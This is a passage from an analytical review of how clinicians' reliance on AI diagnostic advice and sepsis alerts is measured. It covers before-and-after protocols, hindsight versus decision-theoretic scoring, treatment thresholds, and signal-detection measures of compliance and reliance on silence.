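Most evidence from before-and-after experiments comes from lay people or novices, like the hotel-review participants. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, and 20 of them used such participants. Two papers from overlapping teams in Milan are valuable because they studied medical professionals. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined the results of experiments with more than 300 professionals in six diagnostic settings. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applied a larger set of measures to largely the same data.

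In every experiment, participants diagnosed a real past case, saw the AI's answer and then diagnosed the case again. The AI was usually a simulation that the researchers had set to be between 70% and 80% accurate.

| Setting | Participants | Cases | Switch fraction | "Appropriate reliance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 | 120 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Spinal X-ray | 7 | 12 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| ECG | 21 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
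| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 274 in all three | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | | 30 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Endoscopy: colitis severity | | 30 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Pooled | | | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Diagnostic accuracy rose after the advice, by an average of 2 percentage points according to the abstract and 3.5 points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.1) according to the pooled estimate in the results. The gain ranged from 1 point for knee MRI to 9 points for spinal X-rays.

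The headline finding is that appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%. It is easy to read this as meaning that clinicians used the advice badly in most cases, but the measure doesn't support that reading. Cabitza and colleagues define it as

$$\text{AR} = \frac{C + H + S + U + D}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of all cases, including those in which the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. $S$ counts cases in which both were wrong at first and the clinician ended up right. $U$ counts cases in which all three answers were right and the clinician's confidence went up. $D$ counts cases in which all three were wrong and confidence went down.

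Agreement on the right answer therefore counts only if it makes the clinician more confident. A radiologist who is certain of a correct diagnosis and remains certain after the AI confirms it scores nothing for that case. If she and the AI were both right every time and she was always fully confident, her appropriate reliance would be zero. For clinician X, the disagreements contribute 35 cases out of 200, or 17.5%. Depending on how X's confidence changed in the other 150 cases, the same decisions could produce any score from 17.5% to 92.5%. Cabitza and colleagues label scores below 0.3 "poor" and scores of 0.6 or more "excellent", but a low score may only mean that clinicians were often right and already sure of it.

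The two papers also report very different values of this measure. Cabitza and colleagues give 0.28 overall and 0.17 for ECG, whereas Campagner and colleagues give 0.51 and 0.52. The values may differ partly because of how confidence was handled. Only five of the six settings contributed to the pooled confidence result, and *Under what influence* mentions no confidence ratings in its description of the ECG experiment. Until someone reconciles the figures, the ratios based only on changed answers are safer to use.

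### Disuse and misuse

Cabitza and colleagues conclude that clinicians' main problem was disuse (rejecting right advice) and that misuse (accepting wrong advice) was minimal. They base this on two odds ratios:

$$\text{automation bias} = \frac{L/(N-L)}{H/(N-H)} \qquad \text{self-anchoring bias} = \frac{M/(N-M)}{C/(N-C)}$$

When the four counts are small compared with $N$, these are close to $L/H$ and $M/C$, so they can be converted to RSR and RAIR. The paper's table of results gives pooled values on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to about 0.2 for automation bias and 2 for self-anchoring bias. (The text gives slightly different numbers that support the same conclusion.) Clinicians held about five correct judgements against wrong advice for every one they lost, so RSR was a little above 0.8. They missed two corrections for every error they corrected, so RAIR was about one-third. Clinicians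 accepted right advice about twice as often as wrong advice, but they rejected most of both.

The evidence for disuse is less uniform than the summary suggests. Self-anchoring bias was clear for knee MRI and two of the endoscopy tasks, but the intervals for ECG and the third endoscopy task include zero bias. The orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays showed the opposite tendency.

Low misuse and high disuse may also both reflect a general reluctance to change answers. Someone who seldom changes an answer, whatever the advice, will keep most correct judgements and miss most corrections. The MRI readers fit this description. They switched in only 13% of disagreements, and they had almost no automation bias but by far the highest self-anchoring bias. Telling them to trust the AI more would probably make them switch more often to both correct and incorrect advice. Whether they would benefit overall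 depends on how well they could tell the two apart, which is hard to estimate for a group that rarely switches.

Campagner and colleagues treat the same behaviour as influence, which they define as the capacity of a system's output to change the user's decision or how the user feels about it. Their influence index is the clinician's agreement with the AI after the advice minus the agreement before it, with both figures corrected for chance. Without the correction, the index would be 12.5 percentage points for X (from 75% to 87.5%), 22.5 for Y and zero for Z.

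The influence index can separate two groups that have nearly the same agreement rate. Final answers matched the AI in 71% of cases for knee MRI and 72% for spinal X-rays, but the index was about zero for MRI and 0.27 for X-rays. Participants changed 6% of their answers for MRI and 24% for X-rays. These groups are real counterparts to X and Z. The MRI index should be treated with some caution. When Campagner and colleagues split the readers by experience, confidence or skill, every subgroup had a positive index, between 0.03 and 0.18, and it is hard to see how these could combine to give an overall index of about zero.

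The index rises with influence of any kind, so Y would score highest. Campagner and colleagues add a second measure, appropriate influence, which is how far the appropriate-reliance score exceeds the score expected if the clinician's and the AI's decisions were independent and confidence rose or fell at random. It was slightly negative overall (−0.05). But this measure has the same problem with confidence, because in the chance model confidence always rises or falls. A group of clinicians whose confidence often stays the same will score below "chance" even if they make no bad decisions.

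Different denominators can cause as much confusion as different definitions. Campagner and colleagues report a "deference strength" of 7% and say that other papers call this measure the switch fraction. Cabitza and colleagues report 28% for what seems to be the same measure. The 7% is switches as a share of all recommendations, and the 28% is switches as a share of initial disagreements. The AI contradicted the first judgement in 27% of cases, so 28% of disagreements is about 7.6% of all cases, which is compatible with the 7%.

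### How asking first changes behaviour

The before-and-after protocol reduces the reliance it is used to measure, because it asks clinicians for a decision before showing them the advice. In an experiment described by He and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues tested this step as one of three "cognitive forcing" features, which are design features that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. According to He and colleagues, these features reduced overreliance more effectively than simple explanations did.

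According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), experts who decide first are less likely to use AI advice even when the AI is more accurate than they are. Among the veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues, those who answered first agreed less with the AI, rated its advice as less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first did not make the task take longer, so the protocol may be practical even if it changes how clinicians respond to the advice.

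Both tendencies make RAIR too low and RSR too high compared with what the same clinicians would do if they saw the advice from the start. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the low RAIR in their experiment, and they call the measurement an approximation of real behaviour. The finding that disuse outweighs misuse needs the same caution, because all six diagnostic settings used the protocol. Campagner and colleagues suggest an information campaign to make MRI readers more aware of what the AI can do. If the hospital's system marks the image before the radiologist has formed an opinion, those readers may already follow it more than the experiment suggests, and the campaign could make them rely on it too much.

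Comparisons within the protocol are more trustworthy. If two versions of an alert produce different RAIRs under the same procedure, the procedure is unlikely to explain the difference unless it suppresses switching more for one version than for the other.

A second problem is that clinicians may change their judgement simply because they look at the case again. In the endoscopy experiments, participants watched the video once without the AI and again with its marks on the screen. Some would have noticed a lesion on a second viewing without the marks, but the protocol counts these corrections as reliance if the AI was right. The spinal X-ray results suggest that unprompted changes are not negligible. Participants changed 24% of their answers, but only 19% of answers changed to match the AI. In the remaining 5%, a participant who had agreed with the AI moved away from it. An evaluator can estimate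 this effect by giving some clinicians a second look without advice, and then subtract their rate of change from the rate among clinicians who received advice.

On a ward, a patient's condition can change between the two judgements. If a nurse records an opinion at 14:00 and an alert fires at 16:00, she may revise her opinion because the patient's blood pressure has dropped, rather than because of the alert. The first judgement has to come immediately before the advice and use the same information, or the difference between the judgements will include the effects of whatever else happened in between.

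### Few disagreements, and often no first judgement

All four measures for yes-or-no decisions depend on disagreements, which are a minority of cases when clinicians and software are both competent. If a participant watches 30 endoscopy videos and the AI contradicts 27% of their first judgements, only about eight cases are left, divided between RAIR and RSR. The orthopaedists had only 12 images each. The AI was right 78% of the time, so each orthopaedist saw about three wrong answers, and RSR includes only the ones for images that the orthopaedist had first judged correctly. Someone with one such case can only score 0 or 1, and someone with none has no RSR.

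Campagner and colleagues regard this as a reason to prefer their odds ratios, which use all $N$ cases and so have a larger sample. The gain is mostly an illusion. Cabitza and colleagues calculate the variance of the logarithm of such a ratio by adding the reciprocals of its four components. For X's automation bias that is

$$\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{195} + \frac{1}{15} + \frac{1}{185} \approx 0.277$$

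The two small counts, 5 and 15, contribute 96% of the total. Adding another thousand cases in which X and the advice agreed would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because those cases don't show what X does when they disagree. The ratio can also be undefined when RAIR is defined. Z corrected no errors, so calculating Z's self-anchoring bias requires dividing by zero.

Researchers can create more disagreements by choosing difficult cases or by making the AI wrong more often, as Schemmer and colleagues did. Participants then see a system much worse than the real one, which was 86% accurate in that experiment, and may learn to distrust it.

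Individual clinicians are also hard to compare, because each person's ratios come from a different set of cases. A strong diagnostician makes few errors before seeing the advice, and those are probably on the hardest images, where the advice may also be hardest to evaluate. A weaker colleague's RAIR includes many easy corrections, so it can be higher even if the two would respond identically to the same advice on the same image. Both ratios also classify advice by whether it turned out to be right, which no clinician knows at the time, so a sensible choice counts against a clinician if it turns out to be wrong.

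None of these measures can be calculated for an individual case if the clinician sees the advice from the start, as with most ward-list scores. Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on cases that people judged without AI and using it to predict what a clinician would have decided before seeing the advice. Such a model might estimate that 70% of physicians would have ordered antibiotics for a patient like this one. If the unaided cases resemble the new ones, these predictions could help estimate how much the advice changed decisions on average. They would not show whether the physician on duty would have ordered antibiotics without the advice.

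## Judging reliance by what the clinician could know

RAIR and RSR use hindsight scoring, which classifies advice as right or wrong by what later turned out to be true. Suppose a physician follows a sepsis alert because the patient is feverish, confused and short of breath, and the cause turns out to be a drug reaction. If she would not have treated without the alert, this counts as overreliance, however sensible the decision was. Foresight scoring is instead based on whether she made the best choice given what she could have known at the time.

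Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call these outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. They object that nobody can apply outcome grading until the result is known, and that it can give opposite verdicts on identical decisions. In their example, an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, outcome grading counts relying on the advice as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although no lender could have told the applications apart.

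Under strategy grading, relying on the AI is appropriate if it was more likely than the clinician to be right. That likelihood depends on the information used to estimate it. A clinician who considers only past accuracy will either always follow the AI or never follow it, while one who also considers the patient's details, or which way the advice points, can follow it in some cases and not in others. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the clinician could have known, which is much harder than looking up the outcome.

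### The treatment threshold

The best choice also depends on the costs of each kind of mistake. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain a calculation that Pauker and Kassirer introduced for a physician who must treat or not treat and has no further test to order. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient has the disease, $B$ the net benefit of treating a patient who has it, and $H$ the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Treatment is better on average when $pB > (1-p)H$, which means

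$$p > \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

If missing a case of sepsis does nine times as much harm as treating someone needlessly, the threshold for treatment is a probability of sepsis of $1/(1+9)$, or 10%. An alert with a PPV of 20% is well above it. Of 100 such alerts, 20 are for patients with sepsis and 80 are not. If each needless treatment does one unit of harm, following every alert does 80 units and ignoring every alert does 180, so following them is the better policy even though four in five treatments are needless.

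Hindsight scoring favours ignoring the alerts, even though that costs more than twice as much as following them. Suppose the clinician would have treated none of these patients without the alert. If she follows all 100 alerts, 80 of her decisions count as overreliance, her accuracy is 20% and her RSR is zero. If she ignores them all, her accuracy is 80% and her RSR is perfect.

The PPV is only an average, so a physician who can see that a particular patient's risk is 3% should still reject the alert. The PPV also depends on whether it is calculated per hospital stay or per prediction. For the sepsis model in the Boston hospitals, it was 14.5% per stay but about 4% per prediction, so with a 10% threshold, acting is right only by the per-stay figure. The threshold itself depends on the action. An alert that only prompts a nurse to re-examine the patient can be worth following at 2%, if missing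 sepsis is about 50 times as bad as a needless examination.

### Separating two kinds of loss

Hindsight scoring can also suggest the wrong remedy. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow the advice more often. But when researchers score the same kind of experiment in hindsight, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests following it less. Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman try to resolve this contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

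They define the reliance level as the probability of following the advice when it differs from the first judgement:

$$\gamma = \Pr(D_1 = A \mid D_0 \neq A)$$

For yes-or-no decisions this is the switch fraction. They then compare four average payoffs:

- $R_0$, the baseline, is the payoff from always following the advice or always keeping the first judgement, whichever is better.
- $R$, the benchmark, is the payoff of a rational decision-maker who sees the same case information, the first judgement and the advice, knows how often each is right for cases of that kind, and follows whichever has the better expected payoff.
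- $R^m$ is the best payoff that this rational decision-maker could get while following the advice exactly as often as the clinician did.
- $B$ is the payoff that the clinician actually achieved. (It is unrelated to the treatment benefit above.)

The difference $R - R_0$ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case, and it serves as the unit of measurement:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_0} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_0}$$

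Reliance loss comes from following the advice too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose an alert recommends treating 200 patients whom two clinicians, V and W, would both have left untreated. Lactate is raised in 80 of the patients, half of whom have sepsis. It is normal in the other 120, of whom two have sepsis. As before, a missed case counts as a loss of nine units and a needless treatment as a loss of one.

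| | Followed, raised lactate | Followed, normal lactate | Needless treatments | Missed cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 378 |
| Follow every alert ($R_0$) | 80 | 120 | 158 | 0 | 158 |
| Rational ($R$) | 80 | 0 | 40 | 2 | 58 |
| Best when following 70% ($R^m$ for V) | 80 | 60 | 99 | 1 | 108 |
| V | 76 | 64 | 101 | 3 | 128 |
| W | 66 | 14 | 47 | 9 | 128 |

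The rational decision-maker follows alerts only for patients with raised lactate, because their risk is 50%, above the 10% threshold, while the other patients' risk is about 1.7%. This costs 100 units less than following every alert, so each unit of cost is one percentage point of loss.

V and W both finish 70 units short of the benchmark. V follows 70% of the alerts when 40% would be best. Even with perfect selection, following that many would cost 108, so V has a reliance loss of 50% and a discrimination loss of 20%. W follows the right number, so W has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 70%. V needs to follow fewer alerts, while W might do better if the alert displayed the lactate result. Guo and her co-authors acknowledge that, in practice, a change that reduces one loss will probably affect the other.

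The rational decision-maker still treats 40 patients needlessly and has an RSR of 0.75. Nobody could do better without more information, so an RSR of 1 is an impossible target.

Under this framework, overreliance means that a clinician follows alerts at too high a rate overall, so it can't be judged from a single decision. W does not overrely, despite following 14 alerts that the rational decision-maker would have rejected. A case-level audit can still list those 14, along with the 14 alerts for patients with raised lactate that W rejected but should have followed.

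### What the reanalyses found

Guo and her co-authors applied the framework to three published experiments, none of them clinical. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, and Bansal and colleagues suggested that overreliance had prevented explanations from helping further. Guo and her co-authors confirmed that participants followed the AI too often but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling participants to trust it less would not have addressed the main problem.

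In another experiment, Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants in every condition would have done better by accepting every AI answer, and even the rational decision-maker did only slightly better than someone who did so. The human judgements added little information to the AI's, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people working with the AI outperform the AI alone.

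In the remaining experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the rate at which they followed the AI closer to the ideal, without helping them choose when to follow it.

### The data it needs, and the difficulties in clinics

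The evaluator needs one row per case, recording the information visible at the time, the first judgement, the advice, the final decision and the truth. The evaluator also needs a payoff for each combination of decision and truth. The probabilities come from counting how often the advice and the first judgement were right in cases of the same kind. This is easy with two kinds of patient, but in real records almost every patient has a unique combination of results, so there are rarely other cases of the same kind to count.

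If the evaluator treats every unique record as its own kind of case, the "rational" decision-maker effectively knows the outcome. In the lactate example, it would follow the 42 correct alerts and no others. The benchmark would again judge decisions in hindsight and count unavoidable mistakes as losses. Guo and her co-authors recognize that this method gives only an upper bound. They obtain a lower bound by grouping similar cases and checking the groups on held-out data. Their main results use the upper bound, but they report that the grouped version supports the same conclusions.

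Agreeing on how harmful each kind of error is may be harder still. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (2024) gives the example of a missed cancer that is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, which implies a 20% threshold. If a hospital used that ratio for sepsis, following an alert with a PPV of 20% would carry the same expected harm as ignoring it. At nine to one, following it is clearly better. Reasonable clinicians could choose either ratio. *Development and validation of a sepsis diagnostic scoring model for neonates* notes that those who worry more about missing sepsis will choose thresholds closer to zero.

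The threshold also depends on the patient's values. Suppose a treatment seriously harms 1% of patients and halves a 20% risk of a serious outcome in those who have the disease. The formula that Djulbegovic and colleagues give for this situation puts the threshold at $0.01/(0.5 \times 0.20)$, or 10%. The threshold rises to 20% for a patient who considers the harm of treatment twice as bad as the outcome that treatment prevents. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the definition of the disease and again in the harm of leaving it untreated. This mistake is easy to make with sepsis, because organ damage is both part of its definition and one of the harms that early treatment should prevent.

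Physicians may not accept the formula's answer even when they know it. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of possible pulmonary embolism and leukaemia relapse. Fewer chose to treat as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts. But even though the survey had stated the calculated threshold before the first case, a model that combined the calculation with anticipated regret matched their choices better than the calculation alone. An evaluator could call the physicians' departures from the formula errors, or conclude that the payoffs had left out something they cared about.

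The dataset may also lack information that the clinician had. Suppose V noticed that one of the patients with normal lactate had cold, mottled skin, and treated her for that reason. If nobody recorded how her skin looked, V's good decision counts as poor discrimination. The benchmark is the best result possible using only the recorded information, so a perceptive clinician could beat it.

Including the clinician's own judgement in the recorded information helps, because it reflects some of what the clinician noticed. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this idea to measure what one party's judgement adds to another's. They calculate the best payoff achievable with both judgements and subtract the best achievable with one alone. They tested the method on chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart damage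 and strain as the ground truth. Radiologists' written reports added information to each of five AI models, and each model added information to the reports. For cases where people can't agree on a payoff function, they propose testing whether one model remains better than another under every scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. The problem of private information remains, and they leave its effects in real deployments to future work.

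Advice can also change what information a clinician collects next. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses a rational decision-maker who receives advice and then chooses how much more information to gather. Advice can make her final decision worse, because after seeing it she may decide that another test is no longer worth the effort. A physician who sees a low sepsis score and skips the lactate test may be using limited time sensibly. A benchmark that takes the completed chart as given would not include the effect of the missing test, so an audit should also record which tests clinicians ordered after seeing the advice.

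### An experiment with a biased adviser

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* shows how much the interpretation of results can depend on whether reliance is judged in hindsight or foresight. In its experiment, 46 members of the British public used ten non-specific symptoms to decide whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants read that colds were the most prevalent human disease, influenza was common and dengue was very rare, with six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. They judged each patient, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer.

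Each participant judged 60 patients with each of two AI models. The researchers trained one model on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and the other on imbalanced data, with about nine dengue cases for every case of cold or influenza. The models were 82% and 73% accurate in testing, but the researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each, so half the advice participants saw was wrong.

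Average RAIR was 0.55 with the balanced model and 0.12 with the unbalanced one, while average RSR was 0.58 and 0.75. The researchers interpret this as underreliance by people who may have noticed the unbalanced model's bias and stopped using it. Distrust alone doesn't explain the figures, because people who ignored the AI would rarely have changed their answers, whether its advice was right or wrong. With the unbalanced model, participants corrected 12% of their errors when the advice was right but abandoned 25% of their correct answers when it was wrong.

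Some of the apparent underreliance may also have been good judgement. Participants who believed that dengue was very rare had a strong reason to reject a dengue diagnosis when the symptoms were vague. Hindsight scoring counted that rejection as a failure if the fictitious patient did have dengue. The researchers had generated equal numbers of cases for each of the three diseases before selecting which to use, so the frequencies that participants encountered did not match what they had read.

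Participants also showed signs of base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how common each disease is. Before seeing any advice, they chose influenza about as often as a cold. Advice from the balanced model then lowered the odds of choosing dengue rather than a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the unbalanced model raised those odds by more than half. With the unbalanced model, participants also chose dengue more often as the cases went on, even in judgements they made before seeing the advice. Those first judgements were by then no longer truly unaided, and comparing answers before and after each piece of advice would miss the influence of earlier advice. The participants were not clinicians, who might know the base rates better and be less easily swayed.

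### In defence of hindsight

Anyone can calculate hindsight measures from a spreadsheet of answers, without a utility function or a model of what the clinician knew. These measures also work well when the case itself contains the answer. A radiologist looking at a clearly visible fracture could have known that the advice to discharge the patient was wrong, so it is fair to judge her by the truth. The objection to hindsight measures is strongest for predictions that nobody can make with certainty, such as whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours.

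RAIR and RSR can also reveal problems that need fixing, even if a hospital hasn't agreed on how serious each kind of error is. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 736 pairs of physicians' answers, with and without a language model. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR 64.6%, and beneficial changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. When the model's answer came with a supporting citation, RAIR rose from 34% to 77%, but RSR fell from 92% to 35%. Physicians were more likely to accept advice that had a citation, whether it was right or wrong, and a hospital would want to investigate that.

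Hindsight counts can even make an agreed cost ratio unnecessary, if the evaluator reports them separately. V treated 101 patients needlessly and missed three cases, while W treated 47 needlessly and missed nine. V therefore gave 54 more needless treatments to avoid six missed cases. If missing sepsis is more than nine times as bad as needless treatment, V did better, and if it is less than nine times as bad, W did. Readers can apply their own ratio. Decision curve analysis extends this comparison to a range of thresholds $p_t$ by calculating the net benefit:

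$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

V and W have the same net benefit at a 10% threshold, about 0.139. V has the higher net benefit at 5% (0.168 against 0.153), and W has the higher at 20% (0.106 against 0.069).

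## Responses when an alert fires and when it stays silent

All 200 patients in the comparison of V and W had triggered an alert, but staff may also respond to the absence of one. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished these two responses for warning systems in general. Meyer calls acting when an alert fires "compliance" and taking no precaution because no alert has fired "reliance". "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second, since compliance is also a form of reliance.

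### Patients with and without an alert

As conditional probabilities, the two responses are

$$\text{compliance} = \Pr(\text{act} \mid \text{alert}) \qquad \text{reliance on silence} = \Pr(\text{do not act} \mid \text{no alert})$$

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, 5% of whom have sepsis, and an alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. To measure how the alert affects orders for blood cultures, an auditor needs counts for all four combinations of alert and disease. The table gives the orders when staff can see the alerts, and the orders for a comparable 10,000 patients when the alerts are hidden (computed and logged but not shown).

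| Alert | Sepsis | Patients | Cultures ordered, alerts hidden | Cultures ordered, alerts visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fired | Yes | 400 | 296 (74%) | 360 (90%) |
| Fired | No | 950 | 119 (12.5%) | 285 (30%) |
| Silent | Yes | 100 | 74 (74%) | 70 (70%) |
| Silent | No | 8,550 | 1,069 (12.5%) | 855 (10%) |

With the alerts visible, compliance is 645 out of 1,350 (48%) and reliance on silence is 7,725 out of 8,650 (89%). An audit of fired alerts could measure compliance, but it would include only the 1,350 patients in the first two rows and omit the other 8,650, including the 100 with sepsis whom the system missed.

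Neither rate alone measures the alert's influence. With the alerts hidden, staff order cultures for 31% of the patients who would have been flagged, so showing the alerts raises that figure by 17 percentage points. Staff also order no cultures for 87% of the patients who would not have been flagged, so showing the alerts raises that figure by only about two points, to 89%. For this reason, *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler) recommends measuring both responses against a baseline without alerts.

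The comparison also shows that relying on the absence of an alert can be sensible. Staff who could see that no alert had fired missed four more patients with sepsis but ordered 214 fewer unnecessary sets of cultures. That is an improvement unless missing a case is more than about 53 times as bad as taking one unnecessary set of cultures. An audit of only fired alerts would count the 166 extra unnecessary sets among flagged patients but not the 214 that staff avoided when no alert fired.

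### Measuring the shift with signal detection theory

Signal detection theory separates how well people can distinguish two kinds of case from how ready they are to act. Suppose each patient gives the clinician an overall impression of how likely sepsis is. The impressions are stronger on average for patients who have it, and they follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. The clinician orders cultures when the impression exceeds some criterion. Her hit rate is the share of patients with sepsis for whom she orders cultures, and her false-alarm rate is the share of patients without sepsis for whom she does. From these,

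$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms}) \qquad c = -0.5\,[z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false alarms})]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Sensitivity in this theory, $d'$, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the two groups of patients as the clinician perceives them. The criterion, $c$, is measured from the midpoint between the groups, and a lower value means the clinician is readier to act.

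An auditor calculates both separately for patients with and without an alert:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fired | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Alerts hidden | 74% | 12.5% | 1.79 | 0.25 |
| System silent | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |

The values of $d'$ are almost the same, so the alert did not change how well staff could tell the patients apart. It changed how much evidence they wanted before ordering cultures. The distance between the criteria for flagged and silent patients, 0.76, measures the weight they gave the alert. Wiczorek and colleagues split this distance at the baseline:

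$$\text{compliance} = c_{\text{baseline}} - c_{\text{alert}} \qquad \text{reliance on silence} = c_{\text{silent}} - c_{\text{baseline}}$$

Here compliance is 0.63 and reliance on silence is 0.13. Either measure can be negative. For example, reliance on silence would be negative if working with the system made staff more watchful even about patients it had not flagged.

### How large the shift should be

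Before the alert's result is known, the odds of sepsis are 5 to 95. An alert multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, the probability of an alert in patients with sepsis divided by the probability in patients without it. That ratio is 0.80/0.10, or 8, so an alert raises the probability of sepsis from 5% to about 30%. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22, and lowers the probability from 5% to about 1.2%.

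An ideal clinician combines this information with her own evidence and acts when the resulting odds are high enough. After an alert, her own evidence can be weaker. If she would normally require its log likelihood ratio to exceed some value $K$, then

$$\text{criterion after an alert} = K - \ln 8 = K - 2.08$$

$$\text{criterion after silence} = K - \ln 0.22 = K + 1.50$$

The two criteria are 3.58 apart. $K$ depends on how common sepsis is and how bad each kind of error is, but it cancels out of the difference. An auditor can therefore calculate the ideal shift without getting clinicians to agree on how much worse one kind of error is than the other, which was one of the main obstacles to the benchmarks in the previous section.

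The auditor multiplies the shift in $c$ by $d'$ to put it on the same logarithmic scale as the ideal shift. For the staff in the example, this gives $1.81 \times 0.76 = 1.37$, or 38% of the ideal. They acted as if the odds of sepsis were about four times higher after an alert than after silence, when they were actually 36 times higher. They gave alerts 55% of the ideal weight (1.14 out of 2.08) and silence only 15% (0.23 out of 1.50).

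The conversion matters when comparing clinicians. A clinician with a $d'$ of 1 should move her criterion by 3.58 between flagged and silent patients, but a clinician with a $d'$ of 3 should move it by only 1.19, because her own evidence is better. A smaller shift in $c$ may therefore reflect greater skill, even when the clinician gives the alert the same weight.

All of this assumes that the clinician's own evidence is independent of the alert once the patient's true state is known. Among patients with sepsis, those the system flags must look no sicker to her than those it misses, and the same must hold among patients without sepsis. This is unlikely on a real ward, where fever and low blood pressure both raise the clinician's suspicion and make an alert more likely. The alert then partly repeats what she already knows, so the ideal shift is smaller than 3.58. If the alert reflects only signs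 she has already weighed correctly, she should not shift at all.

The measured shift is also misleading in that situation. Even when alerts are hidden, staff will order more cultures for patients who would have been flagged, so their criteria will seem to differ between flagged and silent patients although nobody has seen an alert. The overlap between clinicians' judgments and an algorithm's can be large. In the simulated consultations in Spain, physicians often made the same mistakes as an AI whose suggestions they couldn't see. The solution is to calculate the hidden baseline separately for flagged and silent patients, then compare each group with its counterpart when alerts are visible.

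Patients who have the disease but trigger no alert are also scarce. The example has only 100 among 10,000 patients, so the 95% interval around their 70% hit rate runs from about 61% to 79%. An audit of this size could not distinguish the 70% rate from the 74% baseline, and auditors would still have to find those 100 patients without the help of an alert.

### Whether false alarms also weaken reliance on silence

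Ideally, compliance depends on the PPV, and reliance on silence depends on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of patients without an alert who don't have the condition. Many extra false alarms can greatly reduce the PPV while hardly changing the NPV. If the alert in the example fired for 40% of patients without sepsis instead of 10%, the PPV would fall from 30% to about 10%, but the NPV would only fall from 98.8% to 98.3%. Staff should then comply less but trust silence almost as much as before. If they start to distrust silence too, they will spend time re-checking patients who were correctly not flagged.

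Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 60 undergraduates, who looked for the digit 3 in blurred images of nine digits. In some blocks, a red or green cue, meaning "threat" or "no threat", appeared before each image. The other blocks had no cues and provided the baseline. For two groups, the cues had an NPV of 90% and a PPV of either 75% or 95%. A green cue therefore meant a 10% chance of a target in both groups, so they should have responded to it identically. But participants relied on the green cue when the PPV was 95% and showed no reliance on it when the PPV was 75%. In the other two groups, the PPV was 90% and the NPV was either 75% or 95%, and this difference in NPV had no detectable effect on compliance.

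Participants in all four groups would have done better by following the cue every time. With the weaker cues, for example, participants' $d'$ was 1.64 in the first aided block and 1.46 in the second, while the cue alone had a $d'$ of 1.93. They gave the cues too little weight, as the staff did in the sepsis example.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found the same asymmetry in an experiment where the loss of reliance would have been easy to overlook. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no alarm, and some had a perfect one. Others had an alarm that either gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but missed no failures, or missed 32 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

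Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect one. Students with the miss-prone system took 0.37 seconds, so misses did not reduce compliance in the same way. False alarms also affected behaviour when the system was silent. Because the false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure, students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But their joystick performance during silent periods was worse than with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge.

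This barely showed in their decisions. When the system was correctly silent, students whose alarm was prone to false alarms agreed with it 92% of the time, compared with 93% for students with the perfect alarm. The false-alarm-prone system did, however, take attention away from the other task. On a ward, the equivalent might be a nurse who correctly leaves a patient untreated when no alert fires, but only after an extra round of observations that delays her visit to another patient. An audit that records only treatment decisions would miss the delay.

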